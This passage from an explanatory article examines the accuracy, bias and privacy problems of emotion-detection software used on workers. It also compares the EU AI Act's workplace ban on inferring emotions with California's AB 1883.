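Programs can also misread workers from cultures missing from the training data. Cowen and colleagues had to adjust their American-trained program for the strength of Japanese expressions before it worked in Japan. An employer with staff from 20 countries would not know which adjustment to make for whom, and a worker who learned to express pleasure with restraint could get a low score for enthusiasm.

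Errors can also vary with sex and race. In the office study, the software recorded a low level of "sadness" almost all day for all nine women but not for most of the men. Kaur and colleagues take this as evidence that women and men differ in how often they express emotions. But the software may have mislabelled the women's faces as sad while they worked, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what the women felt. A manager who compared raw scores would conclude that the women were unhappier. Khan and Stinson's audit found negative labels less reliable for most non-white groups. Roemmich and colleagues worry about labels of anger in particular, because an employer who ignores a supposed threat of violence may be liable for the consequences, and so has a reason to act on a false alarm.

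Employers also find it hard to notice the errors, because at work there is usually nothing to compare the output with. Boyd and Andalibi warn that failures can go unnoticed while they influence decisions about people's jobs. The call-centre worker described a colleague whose performance review, based partly on video emotion tracking, suggested dissatisfaction with the job. Managers began to doubt whether the colleague was up to the role. The colleague may have been satisfied, but managers who trusted the score had no reason to ask.

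## Should employers use emotion detectors?

The debate is mostly about mild uses, such as showing a call-centre worker her own scores or following the mood of a whole department, because few people would defend sacking an employee whose face the software labelled angry. Defenders think employers can use emotion detectors safely if they keep to these milder uses. Some opponents think the software is too inaccurate to judge any individual. Others would ban it even if it were accurate, because they think an employer has no right to know what its staff feel.

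### Uses with safeguards

The case for emotion detectors is strongest where it doesn't matter what the person actually feels. A trainee learning to deal with customers wants to know how she looks and sounds to other people. Software can match observers' impressions about as well as another observer can, so it could warn her that customers will think she looks bored. It would also repeat the observers' prejudices, so a trainee with an unusual face could get bad advice. Burger King defends its AI assistant, "Patty", as a coaching tool. According to HR Dive, Patty runs in employees' headsets and can identify phrases associated with friendliness, and the company denies that it is meant to track individuals.

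Another defensible use is to average the scores of many people, because random errors then largely cancel out. Suppose a detector's scores correlate .24 with how angry people are, the figure worked out earlier from illustrative numbers, and one department is on average half a standard deviation angrier than another. If the errors are random, the angrier department will get the higher average score about 65 per cent of the time with 20 people in each department, 81 per cent with 100 and 96 per cent with 400. With a correlation of .6, it would get the higher score 88 per cent of the time with only 20 people in each.

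But many errors are systematic, so averaging over more people doesn't remove them. Accountants who frown at spreadsheets all day will look angrier than sales staff, and a department with more women may look sadder for the reasons that came up in the office study. Comparing a department with itself, such as before and after a change of shifts, avoids some of this. An anonymous survey would usually be cheaper, though staff who don't trust the anonymity may not answer honestly.

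Defenders also point to safety and wellbeing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, business groups that opposed AB 1883, California's bill on workplace surveillance, wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, and inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Most of these tools could work by detecting a sound or an action, without inferring an emotion. On wellbeing, defenders argue that a false alarm does little harm if it only leads to an offer of help. This is true only if the employer never uses the alarm for anything else, and an employee may still find it hard to refuse to answer even a kind question about her mood.

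### Too inaccurate to judge one person

The objection to judging individuals with emotion detectors is that feelings and faces are only weakly linked, many scowls have nothing to do with anger, and most detectors learn to predict the labels observers give to expressions. The objection doesn't depend on any particular theory of emotion. Even Keltner and Cordaro, who defend basic emotion theory, accept that the link between feelings and faces is modest.

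The theories differ on whether better technology could solve the problem. If the revised basic emotion theory is right, software that combined face, voice and body might become much more accurate. If emotions are constructed, a detector would need many examples of each employee's feelings in each kind of situation.

If staff are angry in 5 per cent of moments and an employer wants nine out of ten alarms to be right, Bayes' rule implies that the detector must be 171 times as likely to flag an angry moment as any other. For example, it could catch 86 per cent of angry moments and flag only 0.5 per cent of the others. With the illustrative rates used earlier, a full scowl was only 6.5 times as likely in an angry moment as in any other.

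Managers also misread faces, so a defender of emotion detectors can argue that mistakes alone don't justify a ban. A defender can also argue that software applies the same rule to everyone and that an auditor can test it. This is a reasonable point, but an employee who notices her manager's mistake can correct it on the spot, whereas a detector's score may reach someone who has never met her. The software also makes the same mistake about everyone with a similar face.

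Someone who objects to emotion detectors only because they are inaccurate would have to accept one that passed a proper test. The test would compare the software's results with employees' own reports of how they felt, in the jobs where the employer meant to use it, and would measure false alarms separately for different groups. To run it, the employer would have to persuade staff to report their feelings honestly.

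### Private even if the software works

Better accuracy strengthens the privacy objection, because an accurate detector would show a boss the irritation that an employee is trying to hide. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the Californian bill, told legislators that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of". It added that workers agree to provide services and that their employers don't own them.

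Some of the harm doesn't depend on the detectors' accuracy. Emine Akar of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, told HR Brew that machines "may begin to discipline us" by nudging people's expressions and altering their behaviour (*California lawmakers look to curb use of 'emotional AI' at work*). An employee who believes that software is scoring her will control her face even if the scores are meaningless. This part of the objection relies on research on emotional labour.

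Recording employees' expressions can invade their privacy even though their colleagues see their faces all day. If Fridlund is right, a scowl is a signal to someone and so not a secret, but a scowl meant for one colleague isn't meant for the personnel department. Employees' consent means little when the person asking for it can dismiss them, as the call-centre worker found when a colleague who refused had to leave.

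Safety uses are harder for supporters of a complete ban to reject. If software could reliably detect that a crane operator was about to panic, the people under the crane would have a strong claim to be warned. Someone who takes privacy seriously can accept this case and still insist that the reading be used only to trigger the alarm.

### Features that companies withdrew and products still on sale

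HireVue, a recorded-interview company, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped scoring applicants' facial movements, before any law required it to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, had complained about the practice to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue said its analysis of applicants' words had improved so much that analyzing their faces no longer added much. Its chief executive also said the small benefit was not worth the concern it caused.

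Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotional states. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. Microsoft closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It made an exception for accessibility tools, such as its app that describes surroundings to blind people.

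HireVue's reason is more awkward for sellers of these products, because it would apply even if faces did reveal something. Analysing a person's face isn't worthwhile if it adds almost nothing to what they have said. Words were also a better guide than faces in the experiment with the talking robot.

Other companies have carried on. The California committee's analysis describes Affectiva, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and sells software that analyses facial expressions. Affectiva advertises a version that also analyses voice, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, and promises a "complete and nuanced understanding" of people's behaviour and thoughts. Emotiv, which makes brain-activity sensors, tells employers that knowing a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" will improve their return on investment. Neither claim shows that the products work, and the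 committee considered their accuracy an open question.

Much of the emotion-detection software sold to employers analyses voices and words instead of faces. The California Federation of Labor Unions told legislators that software from Verint had monitored call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana, checking whether they sounded happy and receptive and showing supervisors who had needed the most prompting. HR Dive cites a report that the market for emotion AI of all kinds could reach $9 billion by 2030, though such forecasts are often too optimistic.

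### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the ban was not in the European Commission's 2021 proposal and was added later.

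Recital 44, a paragraph in the Act's preamble explaining the ban, lists among the technology's shortcomings "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These are three of the four criteria in the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. "Lack of specificity" is slightly too strong, because people scowl more often when angry than chance would predict. The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and the intrusiveness of the systems, so the ban would still have a justification if the software improved.

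*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains how the Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are detailed but not binding. The table shows how they classify some uses.

| Use | Status under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A broadcaster counts how often its news presenters smile | Outside the ban |
| Software infers from a frown or a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Banned |
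| Software detects that a driver or pilot is tired | Outside the ban |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | Outside the ban |
| Software follows the emotional tone of a team's video calls | Banned |
| An employer uses emotion recognition on job applicants | Banned |
| Software looks for burnout or depression among staff | Banned |
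| Software measures anxiety in people working with dangerous machines | Allowed if the anxiety creates a specific danger and nobody uses the data for anything else |
| Software infers emotion from written text alone | Outside the ban |

The guidelines, like FACS, treat recording a movement as separate from inferring a feeling. This legal distinction makes scientific sense, because software detects smiles far more accurately than it detects happiness. It is less helpful to people who object on grounds of privacy or emotional labour. If a broadcaster may count its presenters' smiles, a hotel could probably count its receptionists' smiles too, and press them to smile more. Other laws, including data protection law, would still apply.

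An employer can't avoid the ban by renaming the emotion. The Commission applies it to software that detects an angry "attitude" or measures boredom, but not to software that detects fatigue or pain, which are physical states. The office worker's yawns would therefore have raised no problem under Article 5(1)(f) if the software had labelled them tiredness instead of surprise.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Medical use means therapy with a certified medical device, or help for employees who are autistic, blind or deaf. It doesn't include general stress monitoring. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to look for thieves. An employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would do, and its own convenience doesn't count as a need.

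In their one concession to defenders of safeguards, the guidelines allow a call centre to use an emotion detector for training if the results never reach the personnel department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. They treat monitoring a team's mood as banned, even when the purpose is to prevent conflict. Software that measured only the general noise level in a room, without assessing any individual, would probably be lawful, since the guidelines exempt that kind of crowd monitoring.

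An employer or vendor who breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Smaller businesses have a lower maximum fine. National authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system. The European Commission's AI Office and the national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Before then, AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported no formal enforcement action on prohibited practices, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will read the guidelines.

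The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act from 27 July 2026, did not change the ban on inferring emotions at work. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the regulation added prohibitions on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, and the only rule already in force that it weakened was the duty to teach staff about AI.

The Omnibus delayed the rules for emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover, which the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers and users now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An employer who relies on the safety exception can therefore use a detector for another year before the high-risk requirements apply. The duty to tell people that such a system is analysing them took effect on schedule in August 2026, according to the National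 Law Review.

### California's AB 1883

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. Section 1581 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also forbids using these tools to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system.

California's AB 1883 covers tools that collect employees' communications as well as biometric data, although *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) described it as banning predictions from biometric data. An employer that used AI to infer frustration from staff emails would therefore break the law in California, but not Article 5(1)(f) in Europe. In other respects the European ban goes further. AB 1883 protects current employees, so it doesn't seem to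 cover job interviews. It also doesn't define "emotional state", which leaves open whether stress or engagement counts.

The safety clause is ambiguous. It permits a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may infer emotions or collect neural data if the purpose is safety, or that a safety tool is lawful only if it does neither. The placing of the comma favours the first reading, but an April version of the bill clearly had the second meaning, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads the final text that way too.

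The difference matters for products such as the SmartCap, a headband that measures brain activity to warn mine workers when they are tired. The law forbids collecting brain activity, but the safety clause permits measures to prevent accidents. A fatigue monitor that uses only a camera avoids this conflict, provided it doesn't also infer mood.

The law has a separate exemption for developing aircraft for national airspace, or products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, so a defence company could not rely on the exemption to monitor its canteen staff.

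According to an Assembly analysis, the 18 May version of the bill still forbade employers to draw any inference from an employee's gait. Later amendments removed that ban, along with limits on facial recognition and on inferring things such as religion, disability or protected activities like organising a union. Employers may therefore still use an employee's gait to identify her or, as far as this law is concerned, to assess her health. They may not use it to infer that she is dejected, because the ban on inferring emotions applies whatever the tool measures.

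The unions had argued that the tools are unreliable and biased, and may wrongly label some cultures' ways of speaking as aggressive. They had also argued that the tools reveal feelings workers have chosen not to share. These arguments are in slight tension, but both can be true of different tools, or of the same tool at different times. The unions also feared that employers would use information about workers' mood to discourage them from organising, and cited a company that claimed it could produce a "union vulnerability index". The final law stops AI surveillance tools from inferring emotions for this purpose but no longer has a rule on inferring union activity itself.

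Business groups mostly argued that the bill would accidentally forbid ordinary tools. A security camera can't switch itself off during a strike, so a ban on identifying people engaged in protected activity might have made using one unlawful. They also wanted to assess employees' gait to organise warehouses better, and to exclude independent contractors from the bill. These were strong objections to the early versions, but the final text meets most of them. It no longer restricts gait analysis in general, and it refers to employees where the April version referred to workers and contractors. The California Farm Bureau, in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), still complained that the bill would severely restrict monitoring productivity and controlling access to worksites. The enacted text restricts neither unless the tool uses AI to infer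 emotions or collect neural data.

The Farm Bureau was also wrong to believe that employees could sue their employers, because the legislature had removed that right. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, although a penalty can go to the employee. The maximum is $500 per violation, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a call centre illegally scored 200 employees on 250 working days, the maximum would be $100,000 at one violation per employee, or $25 million at one per employee per day. Officials can also ask a court to stop the practice and award punitive damages.

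AB 1883 doesn't include a start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule for new laws. Barnes & Thornburg gives the same date.
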